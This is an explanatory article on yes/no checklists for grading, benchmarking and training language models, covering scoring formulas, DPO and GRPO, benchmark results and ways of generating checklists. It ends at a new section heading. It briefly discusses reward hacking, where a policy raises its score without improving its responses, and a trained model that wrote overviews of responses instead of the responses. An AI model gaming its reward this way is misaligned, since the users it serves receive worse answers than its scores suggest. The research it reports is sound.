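# Instruction-Specific Checklists as Feedback for Training and Evaluating Language Models

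## What a checklist for an instruction is, and what it is used for

An instruction-specific checklist is a short list of yes/no questions for grading a language model's response to one instruction. "Instruction" here means the user's whole request, including all its conditions, and each "yes" means that the response meets one requirement of that request. Researchers use these checklists to measure how well models follow instructions, to choose among responses or revise them, and to train models.

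*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example: "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'." The checklist for this instruction has three items, covering the number of bullet points, the subject and the forbidden word. Suppose a model writes two responses. Response A has three bullet points, one on the Louvre, one on the Seine and one advising visitors to travel by metro. Response B has four, all about Paris, and the last recommends a travel card.

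| Checklist item | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response have exactly three bullet points? | yes | no |
| Is every bullet point about Paris? | yes | yes |
| Is the response free of the word "travel"? | no | no |
| Share of items satisfied | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Neither response is what the user wanted, but A is closer. The share in the last row is called the pass rate. A response achieves strict success if it satisfies every item, which neither does here.

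Computing and using those two fractions takes four steps: writing a checklist for the instruction, grading each item, combining the answers into a score, and using the score to train or evaluate a model.

A language model usually writes the checklist. Each item should cover a single requirement from the instruction. Dash and colleagues illustrate two mistakes with the Paris case. "Is the response engaging?" is spurious because the user never asked for that. A question that combines the mention of Paris with the three bullet points covers two requirements, so a "no" doesn't show which one failed. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, add that a response should count as acceptable if and only if every answer on the list is "yes". This is demanding because a single missing question can let a bad response pass, and a single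 unnecessary one can fail a good response.

Checklist grading uses two kinds of tool, judges and verifier programs. A judge is a language model prompted to grade. Dash and colleagues give the judge the instruction, the response and one checklist question, and tell it to output only "yes" or "no". *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for building and scoring checklists, also allows a single call that covers all the questions. A verifier program is ordinary code that checks a requirement exactly. Code can count bullet points or search for a word, but deciding whether a bullet point is about Paris requires a judge. Even the code involves a decision about meaning, because a search for the letters "travel" flags "travellers" but a search for the whole word does not.

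The simplest way to combine the answers is the pass rate. Some requirements matter more than others, so Zhou and Tan also give a weighted form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i = \text{yes}]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to item $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, between 0 and 100, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the score equals the pass rate. If the bullet count and the subject weigh 100 each and the forbidden word weighs 50, response A scores 200/250, or 0.8, and response B scores 0.4. A would score higher than B with any positive weights, because it satisfies every item that B does and one more.

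An evaluator averages the score over many instructions to compare models. A system that has sampled several responses can keep the one with the highest score, or send the failed items back to the model for a second attempt. In training, the model learns from the score, as in Viswanathan and colleagues' reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Much the same procedure works for images, with questions about whether a picture matches its prompt.

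### How language models learn from feedback

Training is the use of checklists that needs the most background. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A model with only this training continues text instead of answering it. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may go on with more questions about capitals, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To fix this, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the model further to imitate good responses to example instructions. But these examples don't show which of two passable responses is better or which kinds of response to avoid.

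Reinforcement learning supplies that missing comparison. The model in training, called the policy, generates responses; each response receives a reward, a number that stands for its quality; and the algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-reward responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people, indirectly. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same instruction and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each response a single score $r$, and the usual assumption is that

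$$P(\text{response 1 preferred to response 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so that only the difference between two scores matters. The policy then trains against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what it has seen. Human comparisons are expensive, and many developers now let a judge make them instead. A judge that gives one verdict or score for the whole response, without a checklist, is a holistic judge.

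Developers can grade some tasks without people or a learned grader. They can compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a program against its tests. Training on such exact checks is commonly called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a prominent case, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In its first rounds of reinforcement learning, the reward came only from rules that matched final answers, executed code and checked that the output had the right format. The policy cannot raise such a reward through persuasive wording. But few everyday requests have an answer key. The Paris instruction falls in between, because code can check two of its conditions but the third requires reading.

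### Why one overall score is a weak signal

Suppose a holistic judge grades the two Paris responses as pass or fail. If it reads carefully, both fail, and the training signal is the same for the response that broke one condition and the response that broke two. If it reads less carefully, it may miss the word "travel" and pass A. Nobody can tell from the verdict which of these happened. Dash and colleagues make the more general complaint that a single judgment on a many-part request combines all the requirements into one noisy decision and hides which of them the response violated.

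A finer scale helps only in part. A reward model could give A and B different scores, but it learned its scale from preferences over many unrelated instructions, so a forbidden word may not lower the score much. B might well score higher because it is longer and gives the visitor more advice. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a reward model's standard of quality can be arbitrary, and that this leads to reward hacking, where the policy raises the score without improving the response.

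They object to the holistic judge for a different reason. Without a checklist, the judge has to work out which aspects of the response matter before it can grade any of them. That makes grading harder, and reinforcement learning depends on grading being easier than writing (a difference known as the "generator-verifier gap"). It is much easier to check whether a text contains the word "travel" than to judge whether it is a good response to the instruction.

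All this assumes that a request can be split into separate requirements. The Paris instruction can be, almost by construction, but splitting a request for a moving poem would lose most of what the user meant. Dash and colleagues concede that discrete pass/fail items may not suit subjective tasks. Partial credit also changes what the training rewards, since response A scores 2/3 even though the user would reject it.

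### Instruction-specific and fixed criteria

Explicit grading criteria were in use before instruction-specific checklists. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a written set of principles that apply to every instruction. Lambert gives "Is the answer truthful?" as an example. A model uses such principles to revise its own responses or to compare two responses, and the results become training data. UltraFeedback also uses the same criteria for every instruction. A judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

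Viswanathan and colleagues object that any fixed set of qualities presumes that someone can list in advance everything that will matter. In the Paris example, Response A is truthful, honest and reasonably helpful, so instruction following is the only one of the four UltraFeedback qualities that covers its mistake. But a rating for instruction following amounts to an overall verdict, since the judge still has to find the request's three conditions by itself.

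Zhou and Tan distinguish instance-level checklists, with one list per input, from corpus-level checklists, with one list for a whole dataset. Both can consist of yes/no questions, but only an instance-level checklist takes its items from the particular instruction. A corpus-level checklist for grading summaries, for example, uses the same questions for every summary.

Many lists, often called "rubrics", mix items specific to the instruction with general ones. Lambert reprints one for a request that the model, as a museum curator, suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its first items come straight from the request and require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. The last ones, on clarity, relevance and consistent formatting, would suit nearly any request. Some general items are worth keeping. The Paris checklist, for example, has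 no question about truth, so three bullet points that wrongly put Paris on the Danube, in Austria, with a population of nine hundred would achieve strict success.

### Two algorithms that turn scores into training

Most of the training work on checklists uses one of two algorithms, and they need different things from the score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only to know which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF goal, a high reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this training. For that goal the best policy has an exact formula. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward of a response through the policy itself, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on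 the instruction $x$. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another, so developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs and skip the separate reward model. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

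where $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ a number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. The quantity $h(y)$ is the reward expressed through the policy, without the term that cancels. Each step raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. With checklist scores, response A becomes $y_w$ and response B becomes $y_l$. The sizes of the scores then drop out: 2/3 against 1/3 trains the policy exactly as 1 against 0 would, and the policy moves towards A, forbidden word included.

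Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the sizes. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper relative of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which has to train an additional model of about the policy's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with an average. For each instruction the current policy samples a group of $G$ responses, each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

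$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token, or piece of text, in the response gets this same advantage. A positive value makes the response more likely and a negative value makes it less likely, within limits on how far one update may go. If four responses to the Paris instruction have pass rates of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A response that satisfies two items out of three has an advantage of 0 in this group, but it would have a positive advantage in a weaker group. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no preference among its responses. This happens often when the reward is strict success and the instruction is hard, because every response scores 0. Implementations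 add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does. Dividing by the standard deviation is open to dispute because it magnifies differences in groups whose rewards hardly vary, and Lambert describes a variant that leaves it out.

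## Measuring instruction following by separate requirements

Much of the later work on checklists takes its format from InFoBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that Qin, Song and colleagues introduced in *INFOBENCH* (2024). Evaluators at the time mostly compared models' responses in pairs or gave each response one overall mark. Pairwise comparison takes on the order of $N^2$ comparisons for $N$ models, and an overall mark doesn't show what went wrong. Qin and colleagues instead gave evaluators 2,250 yes/no questions for 500 instructions.

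About half of the instructions, the Easy Set, come from an earlier collection and have fewer than three questions each on average. One instruction is to create a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. Its questions are whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it suits hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews. The last question is weak because people disagree about what counts as helpful.

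The Hard Set is new and averages 6.29 questions per instruction. One instruction, which has eight questions, requires ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. One expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert had to agree that the questions were clear and covered one requirement each. Even so, one of the eight questions covers two requirements: that there are exactly ten reviews and that they come from different customers. Each question is graded strictly, so one two-sentence review results in a "no" on the question about length.

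### Three ways to average the same answers

The benchmark's score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR):

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_{i} m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of questions for instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response to that instruction earns a "yes" on question $j$ and 0 otherwise. The formula pools the questions of all instructions before dividing. An evaluator could also average the pass rates of the individual instructions, or count only the responses with strict success. The three measures can differ substantially. Suppose a model answers two instructions, and one response meets 3 of 3 items while the other meets 4 of 8.

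| Measure | Calculation | Score | If the second response met one more item | If the first response missed one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRFR | 7/11 | 64% | 73% | 55% |
| Mean pass rate | (3/3 + 4/8) / 2 | 75% | 81% | 58% |
| Strict success | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

DRFR weights every requirement equally across the whole benchmark, so instructions with long checklists count for more. In InFoBench, the Hard Set has half of the instructions but 69% of the questions. The mean pass rate weights every instruction equally, so an item on a short checklist counts for more than an item on a long one. Strict success requires a response to meet every item, so a response that meets seven of eight items scores the same as one that meets none.

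Benchmarks use many names for these measures. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses "Overall Pass Rate" for strict success and "Micro Rubric Pass Rate" for DRFR. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call them the task-level and constraint-level pass rates.

ComplexIF also shows that strict success can be much lower than the share of items met. It is a benchmark of conversations in which the user adds conditions at different turns, and the final response has to meet all of them. One part has conditions that code can check, and the other has yes/no items, most of which a judge evaluates. On the yes/no part, 14 models met 90.6% of the items on average, but their strict success rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%.

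A model is less likely to meet every item on a longer list, mostly because it has more chances to miss one. If it meets each item with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it completes a two-item list 81% of the time and a 17-item list 17% of the time. Xu and colleagues found a similar decline in strict success, from 75.7% on tasks with one to three items to 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20. The share of items met stayed between 84% and 93%, so the individual items did not get much harder.

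Strict success on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to strict success on another with longer lists. *RubricEval*, a 2026 collection for testing judges, draws 20,685 items from several benchmarks, including InFoBench, and the average list ranges from about 2.5 items per instruction in one source to almost ten in another.

### How well people and GPT-4 agreed on the answers

Separate questions are worth using only if people answer them more consistently than they give overall marks. Qin and colleagues tested this on 50 instructions, 25 from each set, with responses from five models. Three experts in language processing marked every response from 1 to 5 and then answered the checklist questions about it. The researchers turned both into a score per response and, for each instruction, recorded which model in each pair had done better or whether they had tied. The experts' agreement on these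 comparisons, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53 with checklist scores and 0.28 with overall marks. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

That is a large improvement, although 0.53 still counts as moderate agreement. Some of the improvement may have come from the experts having already read every response by the time they answered the questions, which they always did after giving their marks so that the questions could not influence them. Qin and colleagues also describe the advantage as greatest on the Hard Set, but their figures show a larger gap on the Easy Set (0.30) than on the Hard Set (0.19).

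They then compared cheaper graders with the experts, taking the experts' majority answer as correct.

| Grader | Cost (US dollars) | Time | Answers matching the experts | Comparisons of two models matching the experts | Comparisons with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 1,416 | 24 hours | (standard) | (standard) | (standard) |
| Crowd workers | 187.50 | 36 hours | 84% | 51.6% | 13.7% |
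| GPT-4 | 19.40 | 1 hour | 89% | 59.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 was cheaper, faster and more accurate than the crowd workers, and Qin and colleagues used it to grade the whole benchmark. Its results in the last two columns are weaker. When only a few questions separate two responses, one wrong answer can turn a tie into a win, so GPT-4 disagreed with the experts in 41% of comparisons with an error rate of 11% on single questions. In nearly all of those disagreements, either GPT-4 or the experts called a tie, and GPT-4 rarely preferred the response that the experts thought worse.

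The 89% is also a raw match rate, which overstates agreement when most of the answers are "yes". In Xu and colleagues' study, any two of the three judges, all far newer than GPT-4, gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of items. But about 90% of the items pass under any judge, and after correction for chance the agreement is only 0.53 to 0.64. Such judging errors largely average out when an evaluator compares models over thousands of items. They matter more when the score of a single response is used, as in training.

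### Weights, languages and conversations

Qin and colleagues say their benchmark is small because writing questions by hand is slow. WildBench, which Lin and colleagues published the same year, has language models write the checklists for 1,024 requests from real conversations with chatbots. The judge uses the checklist as a guide to give a response an overall score or choose the better of two responses, without computing a pass rate.

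DRFR also gives every question the same weight. Suppose a user wants a warm letter from a parent to a child, and the checklist has one question about the form and one about the tone. A cold letter and a warm shopping list both score 50%, although the letter is only disappointing and the shopping list is useless. In *TOWER*, Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo arrange InFoBench's questions in a tree, with the basic questions at the top and the ones that qualify them underneath. A question on level $\ell$ gets the weight $1/\ell$. "Is the text a letter?" then counts 1 and "Is it warm and supportive?" counts 1/2, so the cold letter scores 67% and the shopping list 33%.

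To find out whether people share these priorities, Ziems and colleagues asked four students to rank each instruction's questions by importance. The order from the tree had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the students' orders, close to the 0.74 among the students. When GPT-4-Turbo rated each question's importance directly from 1 to 5, the correlation was only 0.28. This is good evidence for the order but not for the size of the weights, since weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 would produce the same correlation as 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

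Scoring with the tree weights instead of DRFR moved Llama-3-70B from second to fourth of seven models, which implies that the model missed relatively many of the basic questions. Where the two measures disagreed most about which response was better, human annotators agreed with the tree weights 68% of the time.

*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to six languages: English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The checklist questions stay in English for every language, so that a badly translated question can't lower the score in Hindi, for example. The judge sees the English instruction next to the translated one. The benchmark leaves out conditions that depend on a particular language, such as capital letters or alliteration.

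Its results again show how much the choice of measure matters, since GPT-4o's pooled rate alone might well suggest that the language hardly mattered. From English to Swahili, that rate fell by less than three points, from 93.6% to 90.8%, but GPT-4o's strict success fell by eleven, from 76.9% to 65.6%. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 91.7% to 73.4% on the pooled rate and from 70.9% to 34.8% on strict success.

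Li and colleagues also report that their judge matched human annotators 94.7% of the time with the checklist and 60.9% of the time with a score from 1 to 10. The comparison is unfair to the scoring method because it treats any score above 5 as a judgment that the response meets every requirement, which few people mean when they give a 6 out of 10.

Checklists for conversations need additional questions because later requests often depend on earlier ones. *StructFlowBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 155 dialogues with 643 turns. Some of its questions concern only the current request, and others concern whether the response fits what came before, such as whether it incorporates a correction the user just made. The second kind counts double in one of the benchmark's four scores. Every model receives the same prewritten history, which makes the comparison fair but does not test whether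 a model can recover from its own earlier mistakes, as it would have to in use.

### Where the strongest models stand in 2026

The older benchmarks left little room for improvement even when they were new. On InFoBench, the first six models that GPT-4 graded had DRFRs from 78.4% to 89.4%. On StructFlowBench in 2025, seven of 13 models had a DRFR between 0.94 and 0.98, and the leader, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.93 on strict success. All of these models are now far behind the best. Xu and colleagues also describe leading models' scores as near perfect on IFEval, a widely used set of conditions that code can check. A pooled rate on short lists can still identify a weak model but can hardly distinguish between strong ones.

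Newer benchmarks therefore tend to combine strict success with longer or harder lists. *AdvancedIF* (2025), for example, uses criteria written by experts. Mercor's *AdvancedIF* leaderboard has more recent results. Surge AI, a data company that helped Meta build the benchmark, considers *AdvancedIF*'s simple, explicit and independent conditions largely mastered. Surge AI has an interest in saying so because it published the intended replacement, but the scores support its view fairly well.

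*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, ComplexConstraints, as 75 work requests with 1,559 criteria. Its conditions depend on one another, and some are unstated. One request is for a weekly staff schedule at an Indian restaurant, with 18 interlocking conditions on languages, days off, training and minimum staffing. The pass rate is less informative here than for the Paris bullet points, because a schedule that breaks one condition may need redoing from the start. The unstated conditions are things a competent professional would know, for instance that someone who avoids pork for religious reasons shouldn't be preparing it.

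A third benchmark, Scale Labs' MultiChallenge, tests whether a model in a conversation follows earlier instructions, remembers what the user has said, stays consistent with itself and reliably edits successive versions of a text. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a new judge and changes to about 54 tasks in March 2026, so scores from before then may not be comparable with later ones. The earlier score in the table comes from *MultiChallenge Update*, and the latest ComplexConstraints score comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which also lists the company's other rankings.

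| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | about 75% (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, November 2025) | 86.7% (model not named) |
| ComplexConstraints | 40.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, June 2026) | 73.7% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen) |
| MultiChallenge | 65.7% (Gemini 3 Pro, March 2026) | 82.0% (GPT 6.1 Sol) |

The two earlier scores for AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints are strict success rates. The leaderboards with the latest scores don't include a scoring rule, but the ComplexConstraints score is probably strict success too. According to Surge AI, Qwen3-235B, a much weaker model than Gemini 4, met 73.9% of single criteria on a held-out set of similar prompts. If the latest score counted single criteria, Gemini 4 would have done no better than that, which would be odd. If the scoring rule is the same, the best score rose by 33 points in about half a year.

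In June, counting a task as complete only if a model met every requirement on a long list separated the models. GPT-5.5 completed 38.7% of the ComplexConstraints tasks and GPT-5.4 only 4.9%. A much smaller difference in the share of individual criteria met could produce this gap. With twenty independent criteria per task, a model that meets 95% of them completes about 36% of tasks, and one that meets 86% completes about 5%. The leading models' scores are now close again. Six Gemini 4 and GPT-6 models score between 70.1% and 73.7%, a difference of less than three tasks out of 75. On MultiChallenge, the margins of error of the first and third models overlap.

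Models have more room to improve on the code-checked part of ComplexIF. Its tasks have only one to three conditions, but these require exact control over the text, such as placing a keyword at a given word position. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with strict success on 48.4% of tasks, and the average over all 14 models was 25.1%. Xu and colleagues did not test Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so the best current models may score much higher. The comparison between proprietary and open-weight models is uneven because the proprietary models ran with step-by-step reasoning, while nearly all the open-weight ones ran without it. Reasoning alone raised one open-weight model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3% to 37.6%.

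Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the part with yes/no items, with 76.5%, but the benchmark's design gave it some help. The same model wrote the tasks and their items, and the benchmark kept only tasks that it had solved at least once in eight attempts. It was also one of the three judges whose scores Xu and colleagues averaged, and the most lenient of them for 12 of the 14 models. Switching judges changed a model's strict success by 7.1 points on average, about twice the gap between the first and sixth models on ComplexConstraints. But the order of the models barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 between judges.

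## How language models write checklists

Experts can write the checklists for a benchmark like InFoBench by hand, but training needs far more. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore had a language model write checklists for 130,000 instructions. A model can produce a plausible list for almost any request, but making sure the list matches what the user wanted is harder, which matters because grading and training both treat the list as correct.

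### What a good checklist needs

Viswanathan and colleagues want checklists to be comprehensive, natural, objective, and atomic. A comprehensive checklist covers most of the aspects that matter for the quality of a response, and a natural one contains only items that follow from the instruction. A checklist needs both properties for a response to be acceptable exactly when it earns a "yes" on every item. Objective items have answers that software can check, and atomic items each concern a single aspect of the response. Items with these two properties are easier to grade, which matters to the researchers because undeserved rewards often do more harm in reinforcement learning than missed ones.

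These properties can conflict. If a user wants a warm letter, "Is the letter warm?" is a natural question but not a very objective one. "Does the letter contain a term of endearment?" is objective, but a letter can be warm without one.

Dash and colleagues list four common faults: missing requirements, spurious items, items that divide the request too coarsely, and items that divide it too finely. All four can occur in a checklist for the Paris instruction. Response A to that instruction has three bullet points, Response B has four, and both use the forbidden word "travel".

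| Fault | Example | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | No question about the word "travel" | Response A rises from 2/3 to 2/2 |
| Spurious item | "Is the response engaging?" | A correct but dull response falls from 3/3 to 3/4 |
| Under-split item | "Are there exactly three bullet points, all about Paris?" | Response B falls from 1/3 to 0/2 |
| Over-split items | Four questions on the count: at least one bullet point, at least two, at least three, no more than three | Response A rises from 2/3 to 5/6 |

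Over-splitting is easy to overlook because every question in the longer list is correct. But it distorts the weights. The question about the forbidden word makes up a third of the original list and only a sixth of the over-split one. Splitting can also leave fragments that make no sense alone. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, requires the people who correct its lists to keep each item understandable without the others, and not to omit, duplicate or invent a requirement.

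### Direct generation

In direct generation, a language model writes the checklist in one call, using the instruction but no responses. Dash and colleagues place the instruction between two markers and ask for an "exhaustive checklist of yes/no questions". They tell the model to consider edge cases, order the questions from most to least important, and leave out any question that is not absolutely essential, even if a "yes" would suggest a better response. The model outputs only a numbered list, so that a program can split it into items.

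According to the prompt, the answer to each question should be "yes" if and only if the response is correct. No single question about the Paris instruction can meet that condition, since a response with three bullet points may still contain the forbidden word. The condition is presumably meant for the list as a whole.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists before training began, and they stayed fixed throughout. Most have five to eight items, though some are much longer. Dash and colleagues' policy learned more from DeepSeek-R1's checklists than from ones it wrote itself.

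*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reprints an earlier direct prompt that Cook and colleagues published in 2024. Their model first analyses the instruction and then writes a list, normally of two to eight questions. The questions should avoid vague wording and reuse the instruction's phrases where that makes sense. Every directly relevant criterion gets a question, which is a looser test than Dash and colleagues' "absolutely essential". For a question about the causes of a war, covering several causes is clearly relevant but might not be essential, because a correct answer might name only one.

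Some developers place further limits on the model that writes the checklist. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a benchmark with 120 scripted conversation scenarios, for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 688 checklist items. The prompt allows only factual questions, not ones about tone, style, naturalness or overall quality. Claude saw the scenario, the two roles and the scripted turns, but no output from the models under test, so it could not fit the questions to any model's responses. The paper acknowledges a smaller remaining risk that the items may favour phrasing typical of Claude models.

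Viswanathan and colleagues object to direct generation mainly because the list may only repeat the instruction. For example, a request for a persuasive cover letter might produce the item "Is the cover letter persuasive?". The judge would then have to decide what makes a letter persuasive, as a holistic judge does.

### Candidate-based generation

Viswanathan and colleagues' alternative starts from failures. They define a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes a response fail, so they show the writer some responses that are likely to fail. For each instruction, the procedure is as follows:

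1. Four small models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, supply candidate responses of varying quality.
2. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the instruction and the candidates and writes a checklist of all the ways in which a response could fail.
3. The same large model gives each item a weight from 0 to 100 for its importance.
4. The researchers add one universal item, with a weight of 100, to every list.

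For the cover letter, the small models might leave out the name of the job, invent work experience or write three pages. Questions about these mistakes are easier to answer than a question about persuasiveness, and the user would probably agree that they matter, even though the request didn't mention them.

Viswanathan and colleagues added the universal item after early training runs in which the model being trained sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The item checks both whether the response addresses the request without off-topic material and whether its tone suits the context, so it isn't atomic by their own standard.

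The finished lists vary in how closely they follow the request. For "make a sentence with 'dense'", the list has two items: whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (75). Another user wanted to know how dyspraxia, a disorder of movement and coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. That list has five items:

| Checklist item | Weight |
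|---|---|
| Does the text explain how dyspraxia affects incident command? | 100 |
| Does it have a logical flow of information? | 90 |
| Does it cover multiple ways in which dyspraxia has an impact? | 80 |
| Is it free of irrelevant information? | 75 |
| Is it concise? | 75 |

The items on logical flow, relevance and concision would suit nearly any question, yet they account for 240 of the 420 points, or 57%. Concision is also a doubtful requirement, since a fire officer with dyspraxia may well want a long answer. The method naturally produces such items because small models often ramble, so rambling appears among the failures even when the user never asked for brevity.

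### Which of the two methods writes better lists

Viswanathan and colleagues generated both kinds of list for all 500 InFoBench instructions. GPT-4o graded all the lists without being told which method had produced each one. The researchers also graded the lists for 50 Easy Set instructions themselves.

| Property | Researchers: direct | Researchers: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
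|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 38.0% | 56.0% | 40.6% | 51.2% |
| Atomicity | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Objectiveness | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Naturalness | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |

Both graders preferred the candidate-based lists overall and found the direct ones slightly more natural. They disagreed on comprehensiveness, although Viswanathan and colleagues call the trends consistent. The researchers rated candidate-based lists eight points higher on this measure, while GPT-4o rated them more than four points lower. The different instructions may explain this. A short request leaves much unsaid, which sample failures can reveal. A long request states most of its conditions, and a writer focused on failures may skip those that every candidate met.

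On atomicity, the researchers' ratings showed a gap of 22 points, while GPT-4o's showed almost none. The difference in instructions does not explain this well. The full benchmark has longer instructions, which give the writer more conditions to combine in one question, so direct lists should score lower there than on the Easy Set, yet GPT-4o gave them 98.6. It seems more likely that GPT-4o missed many compound questions.

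The manual comparison is also small, and the researchers who made it had devised the candidate-based method. Their overall preference was 28 lists to 19. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's preference, based on ten times as many instructions, is much harder to attribute to chance.

A later test found no advantage for candidate-based lists. Zhou and Tan took 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, which marks one response in each pair as better, and had GPT-5 mini write the lists and GPT-5 grade the responses. The better response scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10 with direct lists, and higher in 70 and lower in 16 with candidate-based lists. The difference is too small to show that direct lists are better, but a stronger model may be able to anticipate likely failures without seeing examples. Viswanathan and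 colleagues' best evidence for candidate-based lists comes from training, where these lists produced the better policy on two of three benchmarks.

### Lists for a whole dataset

Besides direct and candidate-based generation, Zhou and Tan's AutoChecklist library covers three strategies that produce one list for a whole dataset.

| Strategy | What the writer works from | Scope of the list |
|---|---|---|
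| Direct | The instruction, sometimes with a reference answer | One instruction |
| Contrastive | The instruction and responses of varying quality | One instruction |
| Inductive | Feedback or observations from reviewers | Whole dataset |
| Deductive | Dimensions of quality that experts have defined | Whole dataset |
| Interactive | Records of people and models thinking aloud as they evaluate | Whole dataset |

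Candidate-based generation is the main example of the contrastive strategy. If a user supplies existing pairs of better and worse responses, the library skips the sampling.

CheckEval is the library's example of the deductive strategy. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), CheckEval starts from broad criteria, breaks them into questions, adds more varied questions and filters the result. For summaries, one criterion might be fluency, and one of its questions might be "Is every sentence grammatical?" The method is meant to make scores more stable and easier to explain than an overall rating. *CheckEval* (2024) reports that its checklists raised the average agreement between different judges by 0.45 and reduced the variance of their scores.

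People can carefully review one shared list, which nobody can do for 130,000 lists, and every response is judged on the same questions. But a shared list leaves out anything specific to one request, such as the ban on the word "travel".

Zhou and Tan compared four of the strategies on 100 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2019, a machine learning conference, and the authors' replies. The direct and contrastive lists covered the concerns in each review. For the deductive list, the model writing it received three dimensions of a good reply: relevance, argument and communication. For the inductive list, it received 1,000 sentences in which reviewers described weaknesses.

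The shared lists better predicted whether a reviewer would change the paper's rating after reading the reply. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the deductive list scored 0.67 and the inductive list 0.63, against 0.59 for direct and 0.53 for contrastive lists. Direct lists, however, best separated replies for accepted papers from those for rejected ones. These results are not strong evidence for any strategy, because the pass rates correlated only weakly with the reviewers' ratings (0.19 to 0.27), and a reply can answer every concern in a review even when the paper is weak.

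AutoChecklist also has four optional steps for cleaning up a list before use:

- The deduplicator finds questions with similar meanings and has a language model merge them.
- The tagger filters items by a chosen quality, such as how specific they are.
- The unit tester checks whether a language model can actually enforce each item.
- The selector searches for a subset of questions that does well on a chosen objective without making the list too long.

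These steps deal with duplicates, vague items and excessive length. They only merge or remove questions, so they can't add a missing one.

### Lists from preference pairs and reference answers

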